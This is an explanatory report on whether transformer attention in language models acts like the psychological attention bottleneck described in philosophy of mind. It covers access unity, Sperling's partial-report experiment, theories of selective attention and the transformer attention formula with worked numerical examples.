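# Transformer attention, psychological attention and the unity of access in AI systems

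## What is access unity, and how can a bottleneck break it?

Nearly all of today's large language models, which write text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, are built on a kind of neural network called a transformer. Engineers call its central operation attention, a learned weighting by which the network mixes information from different places in its input. Psychologists were using the word long before, roughly for the selection of some contents over others for thought, action or report. Because the two share a name, the fact that transformer attention draws many parts of the input into one result might suggest that a model has all its contents in view at once. The fact that attention runs in many separate copies side by side might instead suggest that its contents are split. Judging either inference requires an account of "in view at once" that doesn't depend on the word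 "attention". Philosophers of mind have such an account, and they call the property access unity.

### Access consciousness and access unity

Access unity builds on access consciousness, which Ned Block defined in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). On his definition, a state is access-conscious if having it leaves its content poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but Block did not require all of them. He was willing to drop speech because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he thought reportability is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

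People with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in parts of their visual field, yet some can reliably guess whether a line flashed there was vertical or horizontal. This ability is called blindsight. The information is in the brain and affects their answer when an experimenter insists on one, but they cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted, so Block does not count it as accessed. He admits that he chose to draw the line there, since access comes in degrees and kinds. By his definition, information that is only present in a system, or only influences its output, is not access-conscious.

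Access concerns what a system can do with a content. Block distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind field comes to mind without any visual experience of the X. That content would be access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Block did not know whether any such case exists.

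*What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) extends the idea of access from one content to several. Suppose that one mental state has the content P and another has the content Q. The two states are access-unified if the conjunction of P and Q is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. In the paper's example, a person sees a book while feeling a pain. She can report each separately, but she can also report them together, reason about them jointly, and act on both, by looking in the book for a remedy or by putting it down to ease the pain.

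Access unity is distinct from two related kinds of unity, phenomenal unity and binding. Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both together, as when seeing the book and feeling the pain are parts of a single experience. Binding, which Bayne and Chalmers discuss under objectual unity, ties several features to one object, so that a person who sees a red square and a blue circle does not report a red circle and a blue square. The book and the pain are not features of one object, so they need no binding, but they can still be access-unified.

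Two contents are access-unified if a system *could* use them together, whether or not it is doing so, and most of the time it isn't. Block's word "poised" already implies this. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* glosses it as being disposed to do something in a certain way. An observer who sees a system use P while ignoring Q therefore learns nothing about whether P and Q are access-unified. The observer has to know what would have happened if the task had required both.

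Accessibility also changes over time. Block compares it to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be later, when his wife has it. So a claim of access unity always applies to a particular time. If a person consults P and writes it down, then does the same with Q, she can read both off the paper and end up with the conjunction, but that doesn't show that she had it at the start.

### The bottleneck argument

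Bayne and Chalmers argue that a person who could report P, and could at the same moment report Q, may still be unable to report both together. They therefore reject the thesis that, necessarily, any set of access-conscious states that a subject has at a time is access-unified. They note that the thesis is too strong for large sets, because the conjunction of everything a person could report at a given moment would be too complex for anyone to report. They argue that it is false even when limited to pairs.

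1. Suppose that contents reach report, reasoning and control only through a passage that carries a limited amount of information at one time.
2. Let P be a content that nearly fills the passage, and let Q be another of about the same size.
3. P can get through if the system calls for it, and so can Q. Each is therefore available, and each is access-conscious.
4. P and Q together exceed what the passage can carry. The conjunction is therefore not available, and the two states are not access-unified.

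If the passage can carry five letters, and P and Q are different four-letter strings, either string fits but both together do not. Neither content has to come close to filling the passage, as long as the two together exceed its capacity. They must also be independent of each other, because if Q follows from P, or a short code covers them both, the conjunction may take up no more room than P alone.

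This breakdown is odd because no content is out of reach. Any letter of P can probably get through alongside any letter of Q, and unity fails only when the system needs too many letters at once. Whether two contents are unified therefore depends on how large they are. Every finite system has some limit, so the interesting question is how large the contents can be before a given system reaches it.

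A bottleneck also differs from a partition, in which P reaches one set of mechanisms and Q reaches another. Under some definitions of access unity, only a partition breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) calls states access-unified when their contents are accessible to the same consuming systems. Contents that must pass through a bottleneck one at a time can still meet this condition, because the same systems would consume whichever got through. The rest of this report uses a stricter definition, which requires the conjunction of P and Q to be available, because capacity matters under that definition.

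### Sperling's experiment

Bayne and Chalmers give a real example from a famous vision experiment. As they describe it, subjects see three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds, then hear a tone indicating which row to report. Subjects get about 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row is indicated. When asked to report the whole display, they get about 4.5 of the twelve letters right.

The original is Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, and some of its numbers are different. The flash lasted 50 milliseconds. The twelve-symbol cards mixed letters with numbers, and when Sperling's five practised observers tried to write down everything on them, they averaged 4.3 symbols in the right position. In the other condition, a high, middle or low tone sounded as the light went off, and the observers wrote only the row it indicated. They got 76% of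 that row right, which is about 3.0 of four symbols. A score of 3.3 matches a different condition, in which the tone came 50 milliseconds before the flash and accuracy was 82%. (The figure of 4.5 is close to what Sperling gives as a rough ceiling across all his displays.)

The argument still holds after these corrections. Sperling varied the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds on smaller cards and found no systematic change in how many letters people could report, so the length of the flash hardly matters. The corrected figures also show the same pattern as those in the retelling: people could report 3.0 of the four letters in any one row, but 4.3 letters from all three rows together.

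Sperling used the score on one row to estimate how much of the whole card was available to the observer. He compared the method to a school examination, which samples a few topics to estimate how much a student knows. Observers could not tell which row the tone would pick, so he treated that row as a random sample of the card. If they could report about three quarters of the row, then about three quarters of the card, or 9.1 symbols, was available just after the flash. But when the tone came a second late, accuracy on the row fell to 38%, equivalent to about 4.6 symbols across the card, which is close to what people managed in a whole report.

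Each of the 9.1 symbols was available in the sense that the observer would probably have reported it if the tone had picked its row, but they were not available together. The bottleneck argument depends on this difference. The material also suits the argument, because Sperling used only consonants for his letters so that people would be unlikely to read the arrays as words, and random symbols are hard to compress into a short code.

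His eight-letter cards support the pairwise thesis even more clearly. The cards had two rows of four letters, and observers reported 90% of a single cued row, or about 3.6 letters. With joint access to both rows, they should have reported about 7.2 letters from the whole card, but they averaged 4.4.

Bayne and Chalmers also consider a rival reading, on which the observer briefly has access to the whole display, but reporting some of it destroys access to the rest. They reply that their own reading is the natural one, since the joint content does not seem to be available for any sort of reasoning or control. They add that even if they are wrong about Sperling's observers, they have described a coherent way for a cognitive system to work. One coherent counterexample is enough to defeat the thesis that access-conscious states are *necessarily* unified.

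That second answer settles the philosophical question but doesn't help anyone who wants to know about a particular system. Sperling's paper has more relevant evidence than Bayne and Chalmers used. In his last experiment, the tone indicated which of two rows observers should write *first*, before writing the other. Accuracy on the first row dropped from 90% to 69%. Writing the second row cannot have caused the drop, because observers had not written it yet. Sperling concluded that the instructions must have had their effect before any report began. He also notes that people usually started writing a second or more after the flash, when most of the surplus had already gone. So the simplest version of the rival reading, that writing itself erases the rest, looks wrong.

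Viewers seem to be limited by room in memory, which is a bottleneck. One could still count reading letters off the fading image into memory as the first stage of reporting, and the image might fade before viewers finish. But Sperling estimates that reading a letter takes about 10 milliseconds, so twelve symbols would take about 120, and most viewers said the display still looked readable 150 milliseconds after the light went off. Leaving smaller cards in view for half a second did not help viewers report more letters either.

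It is unclear whether the uncued rows were access-conscious in the first place. An observer had to hear the tone, shift attention and read the letters before using any of them. Neither Block's definition nor Sperling's data determine how much processing a content can require before use and still count as poised for use. On a strict reading, only the contents of memory were ever accessible. The bottleneck would then not break the unity of access-conscious states.

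The advantage of partial report almost disappeared when the tone told observers to write only the letters or only the numbers, instead of a particular row. The flash was the same, but the estimate was just 0.2 symbols above the whole-report figure. People could select by position quickly enough to benefit, but not by category. An experimenter who had tried only category cues would have concluded that there was hardly any surplus.

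Bayne and Chalmers think that phenomenal unity survives in these experiments. Each position on the card may look like a sharp letter or a hazy patch, but either way there is something it is like to see the entire card. Experiments of this kind are poorly suited to testing this claim because their only evidence is people's reports, and reporting depends on access. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block addresses how to separate the neural basis of experience from the mechanisms that let people report it.

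### From a single gateway to a working test

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, makes a bottleneck central to conscious access. On this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly can't be reported. Their contents compete to enter a workspace of small capacity, which broadcasts whatever gets in to all the processes, so that speech, planning and memory can each use it. The theory identifies conscious access with this broadcast. The arrangement explains both the unity of access and its limits, because contents that are in the workspace together reach every process together, while other contents can't be broadcast until they enter it.

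Block discusses a similar model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, without endorsing it. In this model, specialised modules send their outputs to a single gateway, which integrates them and passes them on to an executive system that controls reasoning, report and action. Block's sketch of the model includes no limit on how much the gateway can carry. A gateway that could carry everything would make access more unified, so the fact that all contents pass through one gateway does not show that there is a bottleneck.

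None of these authors offers a test for whether some part of a system is an access bottleneck. The working test used from here on is new, put together from their arguments and Sperling's data. A part of a system is an access bottleneck if it meets four conditions:

1. Contents must pass through it to be used. If there is another route, crowding at this part need not keep anything from use.
2. It passes less than is available before it.
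3. Contents compete for it, so that letting one through leaves less room for others.
4. It serves report, reasoning and control alike.

The human evidence is strong for the second and third conditions but thinner for the other two. Observers had about nine symbols available and could report about four, and having to write a second row made them less accurate on the first. But Sperling measured only the symbols observers wrote on a grid, and Bayne and Chalmers say the limit "presumably" extends to reasoning and behaviour. Nobody in the experiment had to reason about two rows or act on them, so the best-known example of an access bottleneck is, strictly, a bottleneck for report.

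The conditions also exclude parts that only limit how much information gets through. A colour-blind eye misses some distinctions in the light, but it misses the same ones however much is in view, so nothing competes and the third condition fails. The mouth fails the fourth condition because a person can say only one word at a time but can still weigh two facts against each other before saying either.

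## What do psychologists mean by attention, and is it the bottleneck?

In people, the usual candidate for an access bottleneck is attention. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent did most to establish this view. In *Perception and Communication* (1958), he borrowed the idea of a channel with limited capacity from telephone engineering. He described two systems in series, a large one that automatically handles everything reaching the senses and a much smaller one that can take only part of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* recounts, the psychologists who followed him counted a stimulus as attended if it got through the junction between the two. If we use the word that way, attention is a bottleneck by definition, and the only remaining question is where the bottleneck is.

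Broadbent was warier and rarely used the word "attention". When he did, he mostly meant the shifting of attention, or whatever controls which stimuli get through. A limit on how much can get through is different from a rule about what gets through first, and a system with ample capacity can have such a rule too. So even if people select some contents over others, we need a further argument to show that they do so because their capacity is limited.

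### Where the filter sits

Broadbent thought that the large system detects only simple physical properties. A person can tell without listening that people are talking in the next room, but has to listen to find out what they are talking about. On this view, the meaning of unattended speech should have no effect, yet people sometimes notice their own name in a conversation they were ignoring. Anne Treisman proposed that the filter weakens unattended messages instead of blocking them, so an important word can still get through. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* notes that this makes selection a matter of degree.

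Deutsch and Deutsch placed the filter much later. They argued in 1963 that people automatically recognise nearly everything in front of them, including its meaning, and that the bottleneck limits only what reaches awareness and working memory, the short-term store that holds a few items ready for use. They were partly right, because the meaning of ignored items does affect later responses, even when people cannot say what the items were. But attention also changes activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, so selection can't all happen late.

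Nilli Lavie's load theory explains why both sides found support. A demanding visual task uses up perceptual resources, so little else gets processed. An easy task leaves some over, and the bottleneck then comes later in processing. Other psychologists think there are several bottlenecks, or that limits are spread throughout the brain. The first condition in the working test is that contents must pass through the bottleneck to be used. It's harder to identify a single bottleneck that contents must pass through if its location depends on the task, and harder still if there are limits everywhere.

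### Selection without a shortage

In 1987 Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann separately proposed that selection exists for the sake of action. Someone reaching into a bowl of apples may see every apple, but they need the position of only one to guide their hand. Thinking requires selection too, since a person solving a puzzle has to work on one step at a time. Wayne Wu calls this the "many many problem" because there are many things to respond to and many ways to respond, and doing anything means linking particular things to particular responses. On this account, an agent with unlimited capacity would still need attention.

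Ulric Neisser and his collaborators had already found that people could, after training, do two attention-demanding tasks together with little interference. Neisser concluded that the limit often lies in coordinating behaviour rather than in processing information. For example, our eyes physically prevent us from looking in two directions at once.

Some philosophers object to tying attention so closely to action. Carolyn Jennings and Bence Nanay point out that a person may jump at a surprising stimulus without selecting the jump from alternatives. Sebastian Watzl argues that people perform some habitual actions inattentively, even when they must pick out a target. Wu replies that selection is present in these cases, though it may have been set up in advance or be invisible to introspection. Even if the objections succeed, they show only that some actions don't need attention, not that selection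 must be a response to scarce capacity.

Robert Desimone and John Duncan's 1995 theory of biased competition describes how selection might work in the brain. Each neuron in the visual system responds to stimuli in some patch of the visual field. When two objects fall within the same patch, they compete to drive the neuron's response, and each suppresses the other's influence. A signal reflecting the person's goals favours one object but does not fully determine the outcome. Many such competitions take place throughout the visual system.

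Competition can select one content even in a system with the capacity to process them all. So the third condition of the working test, that letting one content through leaves less room for others, requires evidence that contents compete for limited capacity, not just that they compete. Biased competition is compatible with capacity being limited or not, though John Reynolds and Desimone present it as a way for the visual system to manage a limited capacity.

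In Treisman's feature integration theory, from the 1980s, attention has yet another function, binding. Some parts of the brain detect colours and others detect shapes. Treisman proposed that attention is a movable window that admits information from one location at a time, and that the features found there are bound into one object.

If this is right, people should sometimes combine the wrong features when attention cannot settle on a single item. They do, and psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions. *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* describes them in rapid streams of items, where observers looking for a target with several features often report a feature that belonged to its neighbour. Something similar happens in space, where a letter in the corner of the eye may be clear when it's alone, but its features become confused with those of letters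 next to it.

Some researchers dispute the theory behind these errors. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë call the binding problem a pseudo-problem, and Vincent Di Lollo thinks it rests on outdated assumptions about how neurons code features. But even if Treisman is right, her window of attention limits only how many objects a person can assemble at once. Someone who assembles one object and then another may still be able to report them together.

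### Evidence for a central limit

People do run into limits, whatever selection is for. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, each passing a basketball. Viewers silently counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking through the players. Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46% failed to report her, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness.

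Some results look like a shortage of capacity. When viewers had to count bounce passes and aerial passes separately, the share who noticed the intruder fell from 64% to 45%. Other results look more like filtering by colour. Among viewers who watched the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those who watched the white team. The gorilla was the same size for both groups, and both had to count passes, so a shortage of capacity doesn't obviously explain the gap.

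Another, simpler problem with treating inattentional blindness as evidence of a bottleneck is that people can take in both contents when they are looking for both. Simons and Chabris summarise earlier experiments in which Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people to judge which arm of a cross was longer, then added an unexpected object on the fourth trial. About 25% missed the object when the cross was where they were looking and the object was nearby. About 75% missed it when the positions were swapped. But when Mack and Rock ran another trial after hinting that something might appear, people typically detected the object in the version with the cross in the centre, even though they still had to judge the cross. So the misses on the earlier trial show which content people selected, not that there was room for only one.

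People who say they noticed nothing may also have perceived more than they report. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants. In one experiment, a red line appeared at the left or right of the display while people judged a cross. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the experimenters told these people about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Perhaps about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or perhaps most of them had a faint impression of the line.

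A larger follow-up found that even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. The effect was weaker when the unexpected object was moving and stayed on the screen for five seconds. In the largest such experiment, people who denied noticing the object were slightly better than chance on its colour and shape, but not on its location. Nartker and colleagues also put the usual question to people whose display had contained nothing extra. This let them separate sensitivity to the object from caution in reporting it, and they found that people lean towards answering "no".

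They tentatively conclude that inattention degrades awareness but doesn't abolish it. Their participants' guesses may still not count as access, since Block excludes the similar guesses that people with blindsight make. Either way, a participant's "no" is weak evidence that no information was processed.

The attentional blink is better evidence of a limit, because people know what they are looking for. In 1992 Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell showed people a rapid stream of black letters containing one white letter. People had to identify the white letter and say whether a black X came after it. They were significantly worse at detecting the X when it appeared from 180 to about 450 milliseconds after the white letter.

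In a typical version, people see about ten items a second and have to remember two targets. According to *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, they usually get the first target right more than 85% of the time, but miss the second as much as 60% more often. The effect peaks when the targets are 200 to 300 milliseconds apart and has faded by about 500. The finding has replicated reasonably well. FORRT's *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2020 attempt as mixed, but the size and duration of the effect in its first experiment were close to the original.

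The blink has two of the marks of a bottleneck. First, more information is available before the limit than gets past it. *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* reports that words people miss during the blink still make related words easier to process. Second, the two targets interfere with each other. *Good vibrations, bad vibrations* reports that the deficit disappears if people only have to identify the later target, even though the stream is the same.

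*The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes the bottleneck explanation, in which people process the features of all items in parallel, but a later stage that stores items in memory and selects responses has limited capacity. While that stage is processing one target, the next target has to wait, and later items may overwrite it.

This story doesn't easily explain why people usually get the later target when it comes *immediately* after the earlier one, when the limited stage should be at its busiest. Defenders can say that the two targets enter together as a single batch, which would mean that the stage has room for both and the difficulty is in starting a new batch. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* lists rival explanations, including a delay in moving attention from one target to the next and a side effect of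 suppressing the distractors in between. If suppression is the cause, a filter shuts the later target out, and the stage behind the filter may have had plenty of room for it.

The third kind of experiment measures delays. Two stimuli arrive close together, and each calls for its own quick response, such as pressing a key for a tone and naming a letter. As the gap between them shrinks, people respond more slowly to the second stimulus, while their response time to the first hardly changes. This delay is called the psychological refractory period effect. In *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Pashler (1994) concluded that there is a "stubborn bottleneck" in choosing actions, and probably in retrieving memories. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* explains that perceiving the stimuli and making the movements can mostly overlap.

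A made-up example shows how the delay arises. Suppose that each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the stimulus, 150 to choose a response and 100 to make it, or 350 in total. If the letter comes 100 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 200 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the tone until 250. This delays the response to the letter by 50 milliseconds, so it takes 400. If the gap is only 50 milliseconds, the delay is 100 and the response takes 450. Within this range, shortening the gap by a millisecond lengthens the response time by a millisecond. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* gives this one-for-one relation as a prediction of the single-channel hypothesis.

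Psychologists disagree about whether people can't make two choices at once or just don't. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts accounts in which the bottleneck is structural with accounts in which people process tasks serially as a strategy. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) fitted reaction times from dual-task experiments with a model in which people apply separate sets of rules simultaneously. Interference sometimes persists after extensive practice, which favours a structural limit, though practice helped Neisser's subjects a lot.

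Of the three effects, this one comes closest to meeting the fourth condition, since choosing actions and retrieving memories matter for report, reasoning and control alike. But it limits how many choices a person can make at once, and does not obviously limit how much information can go into one choice. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can consider the rain and a flat tyre together in making that single decision, so the contents would still be access-unified. The delay is also short, and the person does eventually respond to the later stimulus.

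The refractory period and the attentional blink may come from different bottlenecks. Pashler notes that limits on preparation, perception and timing can cause other kinds of interference. Sperling's limit of about four symbols could be yet another bottleneck.

### Can attention and awareness come apart?

Attention could still determine what people have access to without being a bottleneck. Perhaps people become aware of everything they attend to, and of nothing else. Researchers on this question often use "awareness" to mean experience, but much of their evidence consists of reports, so it also bears on access.

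Robert Kentridge and his colleagues presented visual cues in the blind part of a blindsight patient's visual field. The patient had no experience of the cues, but they still sped up the patient's responses, which psychologists usually take as a sign that a cue has drawn attention. Christopher Mole objected that the patient may have attended to a region of space and not to the cue itself, in which case the result doesn't show that someone can attend to a thing without being aware of it.

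Norman, Heywood and Kentridge answered with an experiment on people with normal sight. The screen contained many small striped patches that flickered rapidly between two orientations. Differences in orientation marked the outlines of two objects, but because of the flicker people saw only a uniform field. When a cue drew attention to part of a hidden object, response times to later items depended on whether those items appeared inside the object's boundaries. So attention seems to have followed the shape of an object that nobody saw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such experiments "perhaps" show attention to objects that make no appearance in experience.

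Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2007 that attention and consciousness depend on distinct brain processes, and that either can occur without the other. The evidence for consciousness without attention is weaker than the evidence for attention without consciousness. People can recognise faces or animals at the edge of vision while doing a demanding task at the centre, but the experimenters claim only that attention was nearly absent.

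That leaves room for those who think attention is necessary for awareness, including Michael Cohen and his colleagues and the philosopher Jesse Prinz. If someone picks up the gist of an unattended scene, Prinz can reply that it briefly caught their attention. Others say the person attended to the whole scene diffusely. Researchers have no agreed way to guarantee complete inattention, so experiments have not ruled out these replies. Introspection can't settle the question either, because checking whether we are aware of something unattended moves our attention to it. O'Regan and Noë compare this to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on.

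Prinz also thinks that attention is sufficient for awareness, which seems to conflict with blindsight. But he defines attention as the process that makes perceptual contents available to working memory, so a cue that speeds up a response without reaching working memory has not been attended in his sense. Prinz accepts that other researchers may define the word differently, so part of this dispute is verbal. His definition links attention closely to access, but it also means that faster responses, which experimenters routinely use to detect attention, no longer guarantee that it is present.

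The blindsight results show fairly clearly that a stimulus can have effects typical of attention while its content stays unavailable for report. It is less clear whether content is accessible only if it is attended to, a question that Sperling's results left open for the uncued rows.

### What the accounts have in common

Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue in *No one knows what attention is* that the word itself is the problem. Psychologists use it for ignoring distractions, searching for a target, doing several tasks at once, binding features, guiding eye movements and staying focused over time, and there is considerable evidence that these abilities are separable. They also use it both for what needs explaining and for the explanation. Some call the bottleneck attention, while others use the word only for the means of coping with a bottleneck. Saying that viewers missed the gorilla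 because they weren't attending to it may therefore add very little to the observation that they missed it.

Hommel and colleagues would stop using "attention" as a name for any particular system and study the many processes that produce selection. Richard Krauzlis takes the related view that attention is an effect of selection processes, not their cause. Guarino (2018) defends this view in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* is more conciliatory, but still concludes that selection covers only about half of the word's current meanings.

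So a mechanism doesn't count as an access bottleneck just because it deserves the name "attention", even in people. The accounts disagree about whether selection exists because capacity is short, whether it happens in one place, whether it binds features into objects and whether it makes contents conscious. When they concern selective attention, though, most of them share enough to give a standard of comparison for a machine:

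1. Some contents gain influence over later processing at the expense of others. The others may only get weaker, as in Treisman's theory of attenuation.
2. Selection depends on the person's current goals, but a striking stimulus can also draw attention against those goals.
3. The person selects something they could perceive, think about or act on, such as an object, a place, a colour or a task.
4. Selection makes a difference to what the person goes on to do, remember or report.
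5. It can change from moment to moment while the scene stays the same, as when someone stops counting passes and looks for the gorilla.

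## What does attention in a transformer compute?

Transformer attention is a short calculation, so it has an exact definition, unlike psychological attention. Understanding that definition requires some terms for the surrounding parts of the transformer.

### From text to prediction

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A token's place in the sequence is its token position, and the model keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each position. "The cat sat" might take up three positions. A word that appears twice occupies two positions and has two vectors.

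Each vector begins as a code for its token, with some information about the token's position in the sequence. The model then runs all the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each step as reading the vector, computing something from it and adding the result back in. They call this running total the residual stream. Halfway up the stack, the residual stream at a position is the original code plus everything the layers have added so far.

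After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a high score means the token is likely to come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the system repeatedly picks a token using the scores, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate its importance with a model that has no layers, and therefore no attention. Such a model might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use anything before the current token to predict the next one.

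### Where the name came from

The term "attention" comes from work on machine translation. In 2014, most neural translation systems had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-size vector, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the vector was a bottleneck, which would explain why such systems did so badly on long sentences.

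They kept a vector for every word of the source sentence instead. Before writing each word of the translation, their decoder computed a new weighted average of these vectors, with more weight on the words that mattered for the next step. They called this soft alignment because it could spread the weight over several source words, while older methods matched words one to one. One of their examples was translating "the man" into French. Whether "the" becomes *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* depends on the noun, so the decoder put weight on both words to produce *l'homme*.

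The change made translations much better. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the new system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while the old one scored 17.82. The new system also kept its quality on sentences of 50 words or more, where the old system's quality dropped sharply.

Bahdanau and colleagues remarked that, intuitively, their weighting "implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder". So the name first referred to a method for getting around a bottleneck, nearly the reverse of what Broadbent's followers had used it for. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, notes that cognitive science did not directly inspire the transformer architecture and calls the label potentially misleading.

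The 2014 system was still a recurrent network, which processes words one after another and updates an internal state at each step. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the recurrence and used only attention to relate positions to one another. They applied it within a single sequence as well as between a sentence and its translation, so every position could draw on others in the same text. Any position in a transformer can draw on any other directly, provided nothing blocks the connection, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information from a distant word through every step in between. A transformer can also process all the positions in its input at once, which suits modern hardware, and the team trained a strong translation system in twelve hours on eight processors. Their transformer kept the split between encoder and decoder, but many later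 language models, including GPT-3, use a single stack of layers.

### The formula

Vaswani and colleagues defined the operation as follows:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

- **Q** holds the queries. The model multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, which gives a shorter vector called a query. Q stacks the queries in rows, one for each position.
- **K** holds the keys, which the model computes from the same vectors using a different learned matrix.
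- **V** holds the values, which come from a third learned matrix.
- **Kᵀ** is K with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ compares every query with every key by taking their dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. This gives a table of scores, one for each pair of positions.
- **d** is the number of entries in each query and key. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. With 64 entries, scores of 8 or −8 would be ordinary. They suspected that such large scores make training difficult, because softmax then responds very little to small changes. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.
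- **softmax** turns each row of scores into weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

Roughly, a query encodes what would be relevant at one position, a key encodes what is available at another, and a value is the information that moves between them if the query and key match. Training sets the matrices, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The attention weights differ for every input because the model computes the queries and keys from that input.

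### A worked example

Suppose the text has three positions and we want attention's output at the last one. The query there has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the keys at positions one, two and three. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The output is the weighted sum of the values. Real value vectors have many entries, but suppose these three are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. The output is then 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2. All three positions contribute to it, including the one with the lowest score.

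A transformer layer runs many copies of this operation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. Call the head above A, and suppose that the scores are reversed in head B, giving weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Head B would normally have its own values, but if it used the same values as head A, its output would be about 25.8. Each head then multiplies its output by another learned matrix to produce a vector as long as the residual stream, and the model adds both vectors to the stream at the last position.

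The effect of the addition depends on those last matrices. If A writes to one entry of the residual stream and B to another, the stream gains 14.2 in one place and 25.8 in the other, and later layers can use either or both. If both write to the same entry, that entry gains 40, and later layers can't separate the two contributions. Elhage and colleagues note that heads work with small parts of a very large vector, so they can easily write to separate parts and not interact.

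A low weight does not remove anything from the sequence. In the example, head A gave position three a weight of only 0.09, but head B gave it 0.67 in the same layer, and every head in the next layer can read that position again. A position with a low weight in one head therefore differs from an unattended message in Broadbent's theory, which doesn't get past the filter at all.

Information can still be lost through averaging, and perhaps through erasure, but a low weight isn't the cause in either case. You can't tell from the number 14.2 which three values went into it, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that averaging reduces resolution. They introduced multiple heads partly to make up for this. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons erase information by adding its negative to the residual stream, where it would otherwise stay.

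The example also shows that heads don't compete with one another. Head A's weights must add up to 1, so more weight on one position means less for the rest, but A's weights have no effect on B's. The original paper makes this a little hard to see because it describes joining all the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same calculation as giving each head its own matrix and adding up the results, with no step that selects between heads.

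All this happens at every position, in every head and in every layer. GPT-3 is an old model, but its published dimensions give a sense of scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total. Its residual stream had 12,288 entries at each position, and each head worked with vectors of 128 entries. A full input was 2,048 tokens, so one forward pass over it computed about 19 million weighted mixtures, though some layers could draw only on nearby positions. So if someone asks what GPT-3 was attending to when it produced a certain word, there are 9,216 sets of weights to consider at the final position alone, and no reason to expect them to favour the same tokens.

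### The causal mask

In a language model, a position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before it applies softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those positions get a weight of exactly zero, which no finite score can produce. For example, if the query at position two has scores of 2 and 1 with the keys at positions one and two, the weights for those positions are 0.73 and 0.27, and position three gets a weight of zero.

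This restriction, called the causal mask, is needed because a language model in training predicts the next token at every position of a text simultaneously. Without the mask, each position could copy the answer from the position after it.

The mask makes the order of a text matter. If a prompt contains a document followed by a question, the question can't affect the vectors the model computes for the document. Positions after the question can draw on both. If the question comes first, it can affect how the model processes every word of the document.

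New tokens can't alter earlier positions, so the system doesn't have to recompute those positions each time it adds a token. It saves their keys and values in a store called the KV cache, which later positions read.

### Why a high weight need not mean high influence

A high attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that a position mattered much to the model's output. The queries and keys determine the weights, while separate matrices determine what information moves. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.67 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.09 and a value of 10. The second position contributes about 13 times as much to the output, despite its lower weight.

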